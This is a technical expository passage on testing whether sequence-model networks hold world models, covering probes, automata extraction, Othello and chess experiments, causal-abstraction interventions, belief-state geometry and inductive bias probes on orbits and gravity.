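The compact models that allow negative "probabilities" are more stable than predictive models. Cifuentes builds them from a table with a row for every history and a column for every continuation. Each entry is the probability of that history followed by that continuation. A one-in-a-million history has a row of tiny numbers, so changing what follows it barely changes the table. A predictive model divides that row by the history's probability, which turns a difference of a millionth into one of a half.

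If every row is a weighted sum of some finite set of rows, then every sufficiently close behaviour has a minimal linear model that approximately reduces to that of the original behaviour. The error is at most a constant times the difference in behaviour. The constant depends on the behaviour and can be large if some of the essential rows are nearly redundant. The result covers only minimal linear models, because Cifuentes found no uniform bound for larger ones. Rosas and colleagues call minimal linear models opaque. An inspector is therefore least likely to find one state per human concept in the kind of state that is most stable under small errors.

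#### A stricter notion of similar behaviour

Predictive models are also stable if "similar behaviour" means similar after every possible history, however rare. Cifuentes measures this with the *residual distance*, the largest difference between two systems' predictions after any possible history. The trick coin is far from the fair one by this measure, because their predictions disagree completely after 20 heads.

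Let Δ be the smallest difference in predictions between any two canonical states of the original system. If the residual distance to another system is at most ε, and ε is less than half of Δ, then every predictive model of the second system reduces to the original's canonical model with an error of at most ε. This is because two histories that have the same predictions in the second system can differ in their predictions by at most 2ε in the original. Since 2ε is less than Δ, they belong to the same canonical state there.

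Cifuentes gives the example of a three-symbol process that repeats its last symbol half the time and otherwise switches to one of the other two at random. Its canonical states are at least 1/6 apart. A process with the same rule but different odds for the first symbol therefore has a similar model, as long as those odds differ by less than 1/12.

If the world were the original system and a network the second, the theorem would give evaluators the guarantee they want. A network whose predictions were accurate enough after every history would have to distinguish all the world's canonical states, though it could still split one state into several. This is an approximate version of the one-sided guarantee that holds for perfect predictors.

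Two of the theorem's conditions are hard to meet. The residual distance is 1 by definition if some history is possible in one system and impossible in the other. A next-token network gives every move some probability, so its distance from a world with strict rules is always 1, and the theorem does not apply unless someone first sets a threshold. The theorem can compare two networks, but the condition must then hold for every history, including those that almost never occur. A tester who sampled from the trick coin would need about a million attempts to see its odd state once.

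Cifuentes offers these results as theoretical support for the idea that different networks converge on similar internal representations. That support depends on networks containing models of this kind in their hidden layers. Cifuentes does not test whether they do, but suggests training networks on data from known linear models and looking for those models in the activations.

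## Finding the partition inside the network

Looking for a model of the world in a network's activations requires deciding which activations make up the network's state. This is simple for a recurrent network, which carries a single vector from one symbol to the next. It computes each new vector from the old one and the new symbol, so the vector contains everything the network retains about the history.

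A transformer's state consists of the activations that every layer stores for each symbol in its context, which later steps can look up. Unlike a single fixed-size vector, this state grows with the history. For example, the chess networks of Balogh and Jelasity have 12 layers, each storing 2 × 768 numbers per symbol. That makes 18,432 numbers per symbol, or about 3.6 million by the end of an average random game of 196 symbols.

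The last layer's output determines the prediction of the next symbol, but later steps don't use it, so it is not part of this state. Many studies, including Balogh and Jelasity's, look for the board there. They could miss a distinction that matters only for later moves, even if an earlier layer stores it.

### Merging internal states returns the behaviour

Suppose we knew a network's complete state after every history and grouped together any states that lead to the same output probabilities for every continuation of the sequence. This is the Myhill–Nerode rule applied to the network's own probabilities. Because the grouping depends only on outputs, the groups are the network's behavioural classes, which a tester with unlimited time could find without looking inside the network.

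Internal evidence has other uses. It may save the tester from trying millions of continuations, or explain an error, as when Beckmann and colleagues found the correct intersection in a network that had failed the compression test. It can also reveal a distinction that a network stores but does not act on, which further training might bring into use. But these uses all require evidence about how the network stores a distinction and whether it uses it.

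### Automata extraction from recurrent networks

Researchers first tried to extract whole automata from recurrent networks. Omlin and Giles described a typical method in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996). They cut the range of each hidden unit into a few intervals, which divides the space of hidden vectors into cells. Starting from the initial vector, they fed in each symbol, noted which cell the network moved to, and continued from there until no new cells appeared. The cells and moves form an automaton, which a standard algorithm reduces to the smallest equivalent one.

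The cell boundaries are arbitrary, so one cell can contain vectors that behave differently. Finer cells reduce this problem, but the number of cells grows quickly. Ten units with three intervals each already give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) combines a division of the network's hidden vectors into cells with tests of its behaviour. It uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987, which tests whether the network accepts particular strings. L* groups histories by how the network classifies them after adding each of a growing set of continuations, much as in the Myhill–Nerode theorem, and then proposes an automaton. The method compares each proposal with the division of the hidden vectors, which is coarse at first. Where the two conflict, it checks the network's own classification.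 This either provides a new counterexample to the automaton or shows that the division is too coarse, in which case the method refines it. The method found short strings that networks with perfect test scores had misclassified.

This suits recurrent networks because their state has a fixed size. For transformers, most researchers have asked the narrower question of whether the activations contain one property that people already have in mind.

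### What a probe can show

To train a probe, researchers freeze the network, run it on many histories, and record its activations and the true value of the property for each one. They train a small classifier on these pairs and test it on new histories. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum.

A high probe score shows that the activations contain enough information to determine the property. But activations usually also contain a record of the moves so far, and a strong probe could itself work out the property from that record. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) makes this objection to probes with a hidden layer. She considers linear probes safer because they are too weak to reconstruct an Othello board from a list of moves.

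How much safer they are depends on the world, though. On the five-position line, the walker's position is its starting point plus the number of steps right minus the number of steps left. That is a weighted sum of the moves, so a linear probe could read the position perfectly from a network that had only copied its input.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed *control tasks* as a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. The researcher gives each input a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned anything about random labels, so the probe's accuracy on them shows how well it can memorise. If a probe scores 95% on the real property and 90% on random labels, the 95% is little evidence that the network represents the property.

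A control task would not expose the copying network on the line, because a linear probe reads its position easily and still fails on random labels. Running the same probe on an untrained network of the same design would probably expose it, since untrained networks tend to preserve their input too. Neither test shows whether the network uses the property. Showing that requires changing the activations or finding some other link between the property and the network's choices.

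### The Othello board

Othello is a harder case for a copying network than the line. Each move places a disc and flips the opponent's discs that it encloses, so one move can change the colour of several squares, and which squares change depends on the whole board.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and others trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million simulated games. They trained 64 probes, one per square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) gives an error rate of only 1.7% for probes with a hidden layer. The same probes had an error rate of 26.2% on an untrained network. They could therefore classify almost three quarters of the squares before the network had learned anything, so only the improvement from there to 98% is evidence of what it learned.

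#### "Mine" and "yours"

Neel Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023, but labeled each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent rather than as black or white. With these labels, linear probes recovered the board state with 99.5% accuracy, according to Mitchell.

The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m × p = +1. A network that stores m and p has enough information to determine the colour, but a linear probe cannot read it because the probe can only add activations, not multiply them. The first linear probes failed because the network represented the distinction in a different form, so their failure was not evidence of a wrong merge.

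Both groups also changed the activations that encode the board, and the network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score. Mitchell writes that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the claims of Nanda's group.

#### A bag of heuristics

A network can compute the right board in a way that nobody would call a good model of Othello. In 2024, students in a training programme that Nanda had created studied how Othello-GPT computes its board. According to Mitchell's summary of their blog post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, they found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, detects that A4 was just played while B4 and C4 are occupied, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Another marks B4 as empty if B4 was not played before A4.

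Individual rules are sometimes wrong, and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always produce the right board. The network's partition may therefore match the intended one almost everywhere in ordinary games but differ from it when an unusual history triggers the wrong combination of rules. Mitchell compares this collection of rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, and notes that such a network could not easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board.

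#### Comparing networks with each other

Yuan and Søgaard tried to avoid the weaknesses of probes by comparing networks directly. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. When trained on the full set of simulated games, all seven had error rates below 0.1% on the next move. When they had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

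Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map that turns one model's final-layer activations into another's. For GPT-2 and BART trained on simulated games, the average similarity after mapping was 93.1 out of 100 when the researchers supplied matching positions and 91.3 when they did not. They also plotted the moves and found a board-like layout. They see this similarity and the plots together as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

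The similarity scores don't seem to support a claim that strong. Two models trained on the same games could make the same wrong merges and still have very similar activations, because the mapping never involves the true board. A raw similarity of 93 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar two networks that use different methods would be.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, provide such a comparison. They produce variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. If two networks use the same method, a variant of the first should be about as similar to the second network as to the first. They tested this on 600 small transformers covering six known methods for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Their similarity score, which is at most 1, was high for networks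 with the same method. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods, but only 0.01 between sorting methods and counting methods. An evaluator could use a test like this to check whether findings from a small network apply to a large one, though someone would still have to find out what the shared method is.

### Chess boards that the moves do not depend on

The results for chess are less encouraging. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six sets of games and four training tasks. Three sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games, and the others contained 500,000 to 16 million games by people or chess programs. The basic task was to predict the next symbol. In a variant, the network had to spread its probability evenly over all legal options. The other two tasks each added a linear board probe to one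 of these and trained it together with the network, which pushes the network to keep the board readable.

On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had each network play Black against several opponents that make only legal moves. The strongest opponent looks one step ahead and plays the move after which the network assigns the highest probability to a single illegal reply. Each network played 1,000 games, starting from ten-move openings taken from its training data. A network failed if it replied with an illegal move or wrongly signalled that the game was over.

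| Random training games and task | Legal moves in ordinary games | Squares the probe reads correctly | Failures against random moves | Failures against the searching opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000, next symbol | 96.3% | 84.2% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 million, next symbol | 99.1% | 91.8% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million, next symbol | 99.9% | 95.5% | 67.3% | 97.2% |
| 10 million, next symbol and board | 99.9% | 100.0% | 69.9% | 97.6% |
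| 10 million, all legal options | 99.9% | 94.1% | 87.4% | 99.2% |

The next-symbol network trained on 10 million games failed in 97% of games against the searching opponent. These games lasted about 52 moves after the opening, and the network made half of them. If its illegal moves occurred independently at their ordinary rate of 0.14%, only about 4% of such games would contain one. The opponent evidently finds positions where the network is far less reliable than in ordinary games. Another 24 networks with a newer, LLaMA-based design did no better, and the counterpart to the first network failed in 98% of games.

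Not all of these failures concern the board. Only 44.5% of the games ended with an illegal move, while in 50.2% the network wrongly declared the game over. (The published breakdown leaves the remaining 2.5% unassigned.) The network may also make an illegal move even when it represents the board correctly. Trying to move a piece from an empty square suggests that it has the board wrong, but the most common errors included moving a blocked piece, which could also come from a poor grasp of the rules.

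#### Unfamiliar openings

The next-symbol network trained on 16 million human games failed much less often, in about 39% of games against the same opponent. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this network kept returning to familiar positions because it had learned to play sensible moves as well as legal ones. So they replaced the openings with random legal moves that did not occur in the training data. The failure rate rose to 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60.

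The highest legality score was also misleading. The network that chose legal moves 99.98% of the time had trained on the same human games, but to predict all legal moves. A variant of the searching opponent that maximises the total probability of illegal replies made this network fail in 95% of games.

#### Does the network use the board that the probe reads?

In the table, training the network and the probe together raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to 100%, but the network failed as often as before. If the network used the board state the probe decodes to choose its moves, it should have failed less often once that board state was perfectly accurate.

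An opponent that tries to make the probe's reading wrong is surprisingly weak at provoking illegal moves, even though it makes the probe much less accurate. Of the illegal moves it provoked from the next-symbol network trained on 10 million random games, only 14% would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. The rest were illegal even on that board.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradients of two errors, one in the probe's board and one in the network's move. An error's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations increases that error fastest. If the choice of move depended on the probe's board, changes that make the board worse should tend to make the move worse too, so the two gradients should point in similar directions. They were almost at right angles in all 24 networks, with average cosine distances between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 is a right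 angle. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically differ from a right angle by about 0.04 on this scale, so the gradients were hardly more aligned than chance.

This last piece of evidence is open to objection because both gradients come from the last layer, where the network has almost finished computing its move. A network could use a representation of the board in its middle layers to choose a move, then pass on a leftover copy that no longer affects anything. Its gradients at the last layer would also be at right angles. The probes also classified pieces as white or black, the labels that had caused problems in Othello. The experiments are good evidence that the networks do not use the copy of the board that these probes read, but they leave open whether there is another copy in an earlier layer. Intervening on earlier layers would test this more directly.

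### Swapping a state from one run into another

An *interchange intervention* tests whether a network uses the part of its activations that supposedly holds some variable. Researchers run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. They copy that part of the activations from the source run into the base run, then let the base run continue. If the network uses those activations to represent the variable, the output should change as if only that variable had changed.

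On the five-position line, the base could be "right, right", which leads to position 3, and the source could be "right", which leads to position 2. After the swap, the network should still accept the continuation "left" but reject "left, left", which it would have accepted without the swap. In a transformer, the swap has to cover every stored activation that later steps read the position from, or the network may return to the old position partway through the continuation.

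*Causal abstraction* uses this swap to define when a network implements an algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. If the outputs agree for every pair of base and source inputs, the network implements the algorithm. The share of pairs for which they agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

In two-digit addition, for example, a variable can represent whether the ones digits produce a carry. The base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which has none. Copying the variable's value from the source to the base should change the network's answer from 91 to 81.

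Variables rarely correspond to single neurons, so researchers train an *alignment map* φ that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back with the inverse of φ. The usual method allows only rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a case where rotations were enough, in a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (the objects match in both pairs or differ in both). No group of neurons matched the steps "compare the first pair" and "compare the second pair", but coordinates of the rotated activations did.

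Agreement under interventions does not by itself locate a concept. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this takes an additional condition, which assigns each concept its own block of coordinates, so that intervening on the block corresponds to intervening on the concept. (These blocks divide up the network's coordinates, whereas the blocks of a partition divide up histories.)

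### Matches that are too easy to find

Whether an algorithm matches a network depends on which alignment maps φ are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, then under mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it.

The most important assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activations. The activations then identify the input, so φ can work like a lookup table, similar to the table of histories that refines every partition. φ itself, rather than the network, finds the input, calculates the algorithm's variables, and writes them into the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the inverse of φ only has to return some activations that lead to the required answer. Such activations exist as long as the rest of the network can produce every answer.

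Sutter and Minder's group tested language models on sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they looked for in the models had a single variable, the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, even untrained models reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Linear maps came close to 100% only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task. This is a reason to prefer linear maps, although the group says it cannot formally justify the preference. A network may store some variables in a non-linear form, which linear maps would miss, but non-linear maps can find variables that are not there.

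#### The reply from generalisation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and grant that the network implements all of these algorithms, because the map lets someone control the network's output through the algorithm's variables. But they don't think every implementation explains something. A good explanation should predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find the map, and after further training.

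The experiments of Sutter and colleagues support this requirement. Their maps had low accuracy on test sentences containing names that were absent from the maps' training data. An evaluator can therefore reject at least some spurious matches by testing on new histories. Choosing histories that are different enough is difficult, since the same maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names.

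Geiger and colleagues also list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. Probes test the first condition and interventions test the second. The third is hard to establish because a network that confuses two street corners can be described as misrepresenting one of them or as correctly representing a coarser map, and its activations alone do not settle which description is right. Geiger and colleagues suggest preferring the simpler algorithm, or one towards which the larger system corrects its errors.

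#### Linear maps can fail too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting alignment maps to linear ones does not remove the problem. Suppose a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the key is", "the keys are"), and we add a neuron that encodes whether the subject is a man or a woman but whose output is connected to nothing. This doesn't change the model's behaviour. But an alignment map can use a coordinate halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man changes "is" to "are". The test therefore appears to show that gender determines the verb's number in the model, even though it has no effect on it.

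A real network doesn't need an extra neuron if one direction in its activations separates the inputs and another, unrelated direction changes the output. The researchers prove that an invertible linear map can link two such directions if the inputs are well separated, and that a rotation can do so under stricter conditions.

They found a case in the addition task. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, but earlier researchers could not find the carry variable with rotations. A map that was only slightly more flexible did find coordinates that changed the answer as the carry should. The researchers then deleted the two dimensions that the map had found. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with 99.1% after deleting two random dimensions, so the model hardly needs them to add. (Networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence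 but not proof.)

A plot of the two dimensions shows the same thing. In a genuine case, such as number agreement, inputs with singular subjects already lie in the region that produces singular verbs. In the addition task, all inputs lay in a neutral region where the answer doesn't change, and only the intervention moved them out of it.

A successful swap is therefore not enough to show that the network represents a world state. The evaluator should also delete the supposed state and check that the network's choices get worse, and should repeat the search on an untrained network. Testing longer continuations would also help. If the swapped coordinates hold the walker's position, all later moves should fit the new position, which is much less likely to happen by accident than a change in one answer.

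### When the state is a belief

In all these examples, the history determines the true state. Often it doesn't, and the best a network can do is assign a probability to each possible state. This set of probabilities is called a *belief state*.

Suppose the walker starts at an unknown position, with all five equally likely, and always picks at random among its legal moves. We see it step left, so it cannot have started at position 1. It is more likely to have started at 5 than at 2, 3 or 4, because a walker at 5 has only two legal moves and steps left half the time, compared with a third of the time at the other three. After the step, the probabilities of positions 1 to 5 are 2/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/3 and 0.

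A perfect predictor has to keep track of these numbers, or of something equivalent. Probing its activations for the walker's position would work badly, even though the network had not merged any histories wrongly. The right comparison is with the partition that groups histories by the belief they lead to. That partition can have infinitely many blocks, so researchers look for a shape in the activations instead of a list of states.

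In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Riechers and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from small random processes with known hidden states. A belief is a probability distribution over those hidden states. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur may form a fractal. The researchers used linear regression to find the directions in the final-layer activations that best matched the beliefs. The activations projected onto these directions closely resembled the predicted fractal.

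How surprising this is depends on the process. The probability of the next symbol is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief. In some processes, the next-symbol probabilities determine the whole belief, so any network that predicts well must have equivalent information in its last layer. A better test uses processes in which different beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones.

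#### Poker hands

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) looked for beliefs in a more natural setting by training a GPT-2 model on over two million simulated poker hands. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 80% accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer reached about 98%. Another probe estimated the player's chance of winning when the other players' cards were hidden, and its estimates correlated with the simulated values at 0.59.

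This is weak evidence for belief states. The rank of a hand follows from cards in the network's input, and the probes did best in the earliest layers, so the stronger probe may have computed much of the rank itself. The main results include no comparison with an untrained network and no interventions. A correlation of 0.59 means the probe accounts for about a third of the variation in winning chances. The chance of winning is also a single number, whereas a belief would assign probabilities to the cards the other players might hold.

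#### Separate beliefs about separate agents

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, return to small artificial processes but add interventions. Two simulated agents respond to each other, and a transformer learns to predict the sequence of their actions. A joint belief about the agents needs a probability for every combination of their states. The researchers prove that beliefs about the two agents can stay separate if they start out uncorrelated, which takes far fewer numbers. If the first agent has three states, and the second has three states and three possible actions, a joint belief needs 3 × 9 − 1 = 26 numbers, while two separate beliefs need 2 + 8 = 10.

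The trained transformer used the compact form. Linear probes recovered both beliefs, explaining at least 99.2% of the variance. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence and left the other belief unchanged. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and the ideal predictions for the altered beliefs. Mixing the old and new beliefs in different proportions gave intermediate predictions, so the network seems to have learned how predictions depend on beliefs instead of memorising cases.

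Of the belief-state experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to showing both how a network stores its states and that it uses them. But it worked because the researchers had built the agents and could calculate the correct beliefs. Some of the other processes they tried could not be steered this way. They also found that merging some symbols in the sequence can make it impossible to maintain a separate belief about each agent. An evaluator looking for those separate beliefs might then find none, even in a network that predicts perfectly.

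## Testing which distinctions guide new learning

A network can store a distinction that it never uses in its current task. Researchers can test whether the distinction matters by teaching the network something new, such as that a street corner has closed, and checking whether it applies the lesson on every route.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues turned this idea into a test they call an *inductive bias probe*. Any small set of examples fits many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is the set of rules it tends to favour. A world model restricts the possible rules to those that depend only on the state. The researchers therefore fine-tune a network (train it further) on many small tasks whose rules depend only on the state, and check whether the rules it learns do too.

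### Two scores and a small example

For a world with finitely many states, each task randomly labels every state 0 or 1. Vafa, Chang and colleagues made 100 tasks with 100 labelled histories each, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on each task, and compared the copies' predictions on 2,000 histories. They did not score accuracy, because a small set of examples may not determine the right label for states it does not include.

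*R-IB*, the inductive bias towards respecting state, measures how often two histories in the same state get the same prediction. *D-IB*, the bias towards distinguishing state, measures how often two histories in different states get different predictions. A low R-IB indicates wrong splits, and a low D-IB indicates wrong merges.

Random labels for two different states agree half the time, so even a perfect learner separates them in only half of the tasks. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A natural way to do this is

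R-IB = 2a − 1  and  D-IB = 2(1 − b),

where a is the share of agreement for pairs in the same state and b is the share for pairs in different states. Here are made-up predictions for four histories on the five-position line.

| History | Position | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, stay, right | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
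| right, right, right, right | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two histories that end at position 3 agree in three of four tasks, so R-IB is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. The other five pairs disagree in 6 of 20 comparisons, so D-IB is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A network that always predicted 0 would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, and one that guessed at random would have an R-IB of about 0 and a D-IB of about 1.

Both scores depend only on which histories share a state, not on how the network encodes that state. Relabelling Othello discs as "mine" and "yours" made the board readable to linear probes, but it would not change either score.

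### Results on the line and in Othello

The researchers tested a transformer and four recurrent networks, two older (RNN and LSTM) and two newer (Mamba and Mamba-2). After pretraining on next-token prediction, all five always ranked a legal move first in the line task, and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. The "untrained" networks started from random weights and went through the same fine-tuning. Each table cell gives R-IB, then D-IB.

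| Network | Line, untrained | Line, pretrained | Othello, untrained | Othello, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346, 0.749 | 0.574, 0.803 | 0.228, 0.990 | 0.632, 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456, 0.718 | 0.782, 0.921 | 0.438, 0.681 | 0.563, 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268, 0.742 | 0.483, 0.677 | 0.708, 0.843 | 0.703, 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260, 0.771 | 0.571, 0.866 | 0.303, 0.929 | 0.682, 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244, 0.785 | 0.617, 0.864 | 0.468, 0.896 | 0.653, 0.694 |

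On the line, pretraining helped every network respect positions, but the transformer still did much worse than the LSTM. Scores were high on the shortest lines and fell as the lines got longer.

In Othello, pretraining did not raise the transformer's R-IB, and it lowered D-IB for all five networks. The drop in D-IB is less serious than it looks, because the untrained RNN's scores of 0.228 and 0.990 are close to those of a random guesser. But the untrained transformer scored higher than the pretrained one on D-IB and matched it on R-IB.

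The scores also depend heavily on the number of labelled examples. With 10 examples instead of 100, the pretrained Othello transformer scored 0.862 and 0.363, because it gave most boards the same answer. With 500 it scored 0.578 and 0.853. Comparisons between networks are therefore meaningful only when the networks are given the same number of examples.

### Grouping states by legal moves

To find out what the networks used instead of the full state, Vafa, Chang and colleagues split D-IB into two parts. One covers pairs of different states with the same legal next moves, and the other covers pairs whose legal next moves differ. In the made-up example, positions 2 and 3 have the same legal moves, and their histories disagree in 1 of 8 comparisons, which gives 0.25. For the pairs that include position 5, the histories disagree in 5 of 12 comparisons, which gives 0.83.

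The real networks showed the same pattern. The transformer scored 0.626 for positions with the same legal moves and 0.710 for the rest, and in Othello the figures were 0.458 and 0.625. The gap was statistically significant for every network in both worlds, so the networks tend to learn in terms of the next-token partition.

It is only a tendency, though, because a network that used only the next-token partition would score about 0 on pairs with the same legal moves. Similarity between states may also account for part of the gap. Positions 2, 3 and 4, which have the same legal moves, are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 steps for pairs with different legal moves, so a network that only confused nearby positions would also produce a gap.

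Another experiment is harder to explain by similarity alone. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Mamba network to write out the whole Othello board. Many of the boards it produced were wrong but still implied exactly the right set of legal moves. The errors were mostly on squares that did not matter for the next move.

Training explains much of this, as Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, show for an Othello transformer. They separated the training signal that shapes the network's activations at a given move into three parts:

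- errors in predicting the very next move,
- errors in predicting later moves, for which the network looks back at these activations,
- and errors elsewhere in the game that change the weights the network uses at every move.

The first part strengthened the network's representation of squares that affect the next legal moves, but had no clear effect on the other squares. The second and third parts helped the network learn those other squares too, but linear probes read them less accurately than the first group at every layer, and the difference grew towards the output. The network still represented these squares, so better training could strengthen them.

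### Orbits and the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also tested a world with continuous states. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The intended state, as in Newtonian mechanics, consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

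Two orbits almost never have exactly the same state, so this version of the test compares degrees of similarity. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 tasks whose answers were weighted sums of the state's components. They gave the same tasks to an "oracle", a simple learner that is given the true state. If the network based its learning on Newton's state, it should have made similar predictions for two states whenever the oracle did. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

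Next they fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. Given 1% of the true force vectors in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, including

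F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))  and  F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five laws did not contain the distance r. The same search recovered the correct law all five times when it was run on the predictions of an oracle that was given the true state.

The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it makes up a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from a single fine-tuned network. If no short formula fits its predictions, the search will settle on a different poorly fitting formula for each sample. The result is good evidence that the network did not learn Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had several laws of its own.

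#### Could anyone have learned the law from these data?

The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but in these systems the planet is at least 500 times lighter than its star, so its mass hardly affects the orbit. Positions alone therefore don't determine the size of the force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues partly compensated by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with bodies of comparable mass, which both move enough that their masses can be inferred from their motion. The search then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, so missing information about mass cannot be the whole explanation.

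The training data may not even determine which physical law is at work. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) considers a body on a circular orbit of radius 1. An inverse-square force and a force proportional to distance can produce exactly the same motion, so even an endless, perfect recording would not distinguish them. Releasing the body from rest at radius 2 would distinguish them, because it would accelerate inwards at 1/4 under the first law and at 2 under the second. This ambiguity does not explain the orbit network's failure, since that network trained on ellipses of many shapes and sizes. But a network trained on a narrower set of orbits could fail the test even if it had learned everything its data could show.

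### Do the scores predict transfer?

A test of learning is most useful if its scores predict how well a network learns tasks that people care about. Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello networks on three questions about the board: which colour has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half, and whether Black has more discs along the edge. They combined the two scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reported correlations of 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960 between this ratio and accuracy on the three questions. They concluded that networks with better scores transfer better.

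These correlations are reported without signs. Calculating them from the published scores of all ten networks gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the new questions. The ratio becomes very large when D-IB is close to 1, so the untrained RNN, whose guesses are nearly random, gets about 23, while the pretrained transformer gets 1.9.

R-IB alone does better, with positive correlations with accuracy of 0.53, 0.59 and 0.77. These results modestly support the claim that the test tracks transfer, since they come from ten networks playing one game.

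Pretraining helped all five designs on all three new questions. The transformer, for example, judged which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy when pretrained, compared with 75.4% when untrained. But pretraining did not improve either of the transformer's scores on the inductive bias probe.

The random labels may be responsible. Few questions people ask about Othello have unrelated answers for two boards that differ by one disc. A network that tends to give similar boards similar answers is well suited to learning to count discs, but in the random tasks it will give many different boards the same label, which lowers its D-IB. This could happen even if the network represents every square correctly. The general form of the test allows more natural tasks, such as those whose answers vary smoothly with the state, but someone then has to decide which tasks are natural.

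### Does fine-tuning erase what it is meant to measure?

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a poor result might come from damage done during the test. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeats the orbit experiment to check this. It compares full fine-tuning with methods that leave most or all of the network unchanged, and tests each on 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training.

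| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

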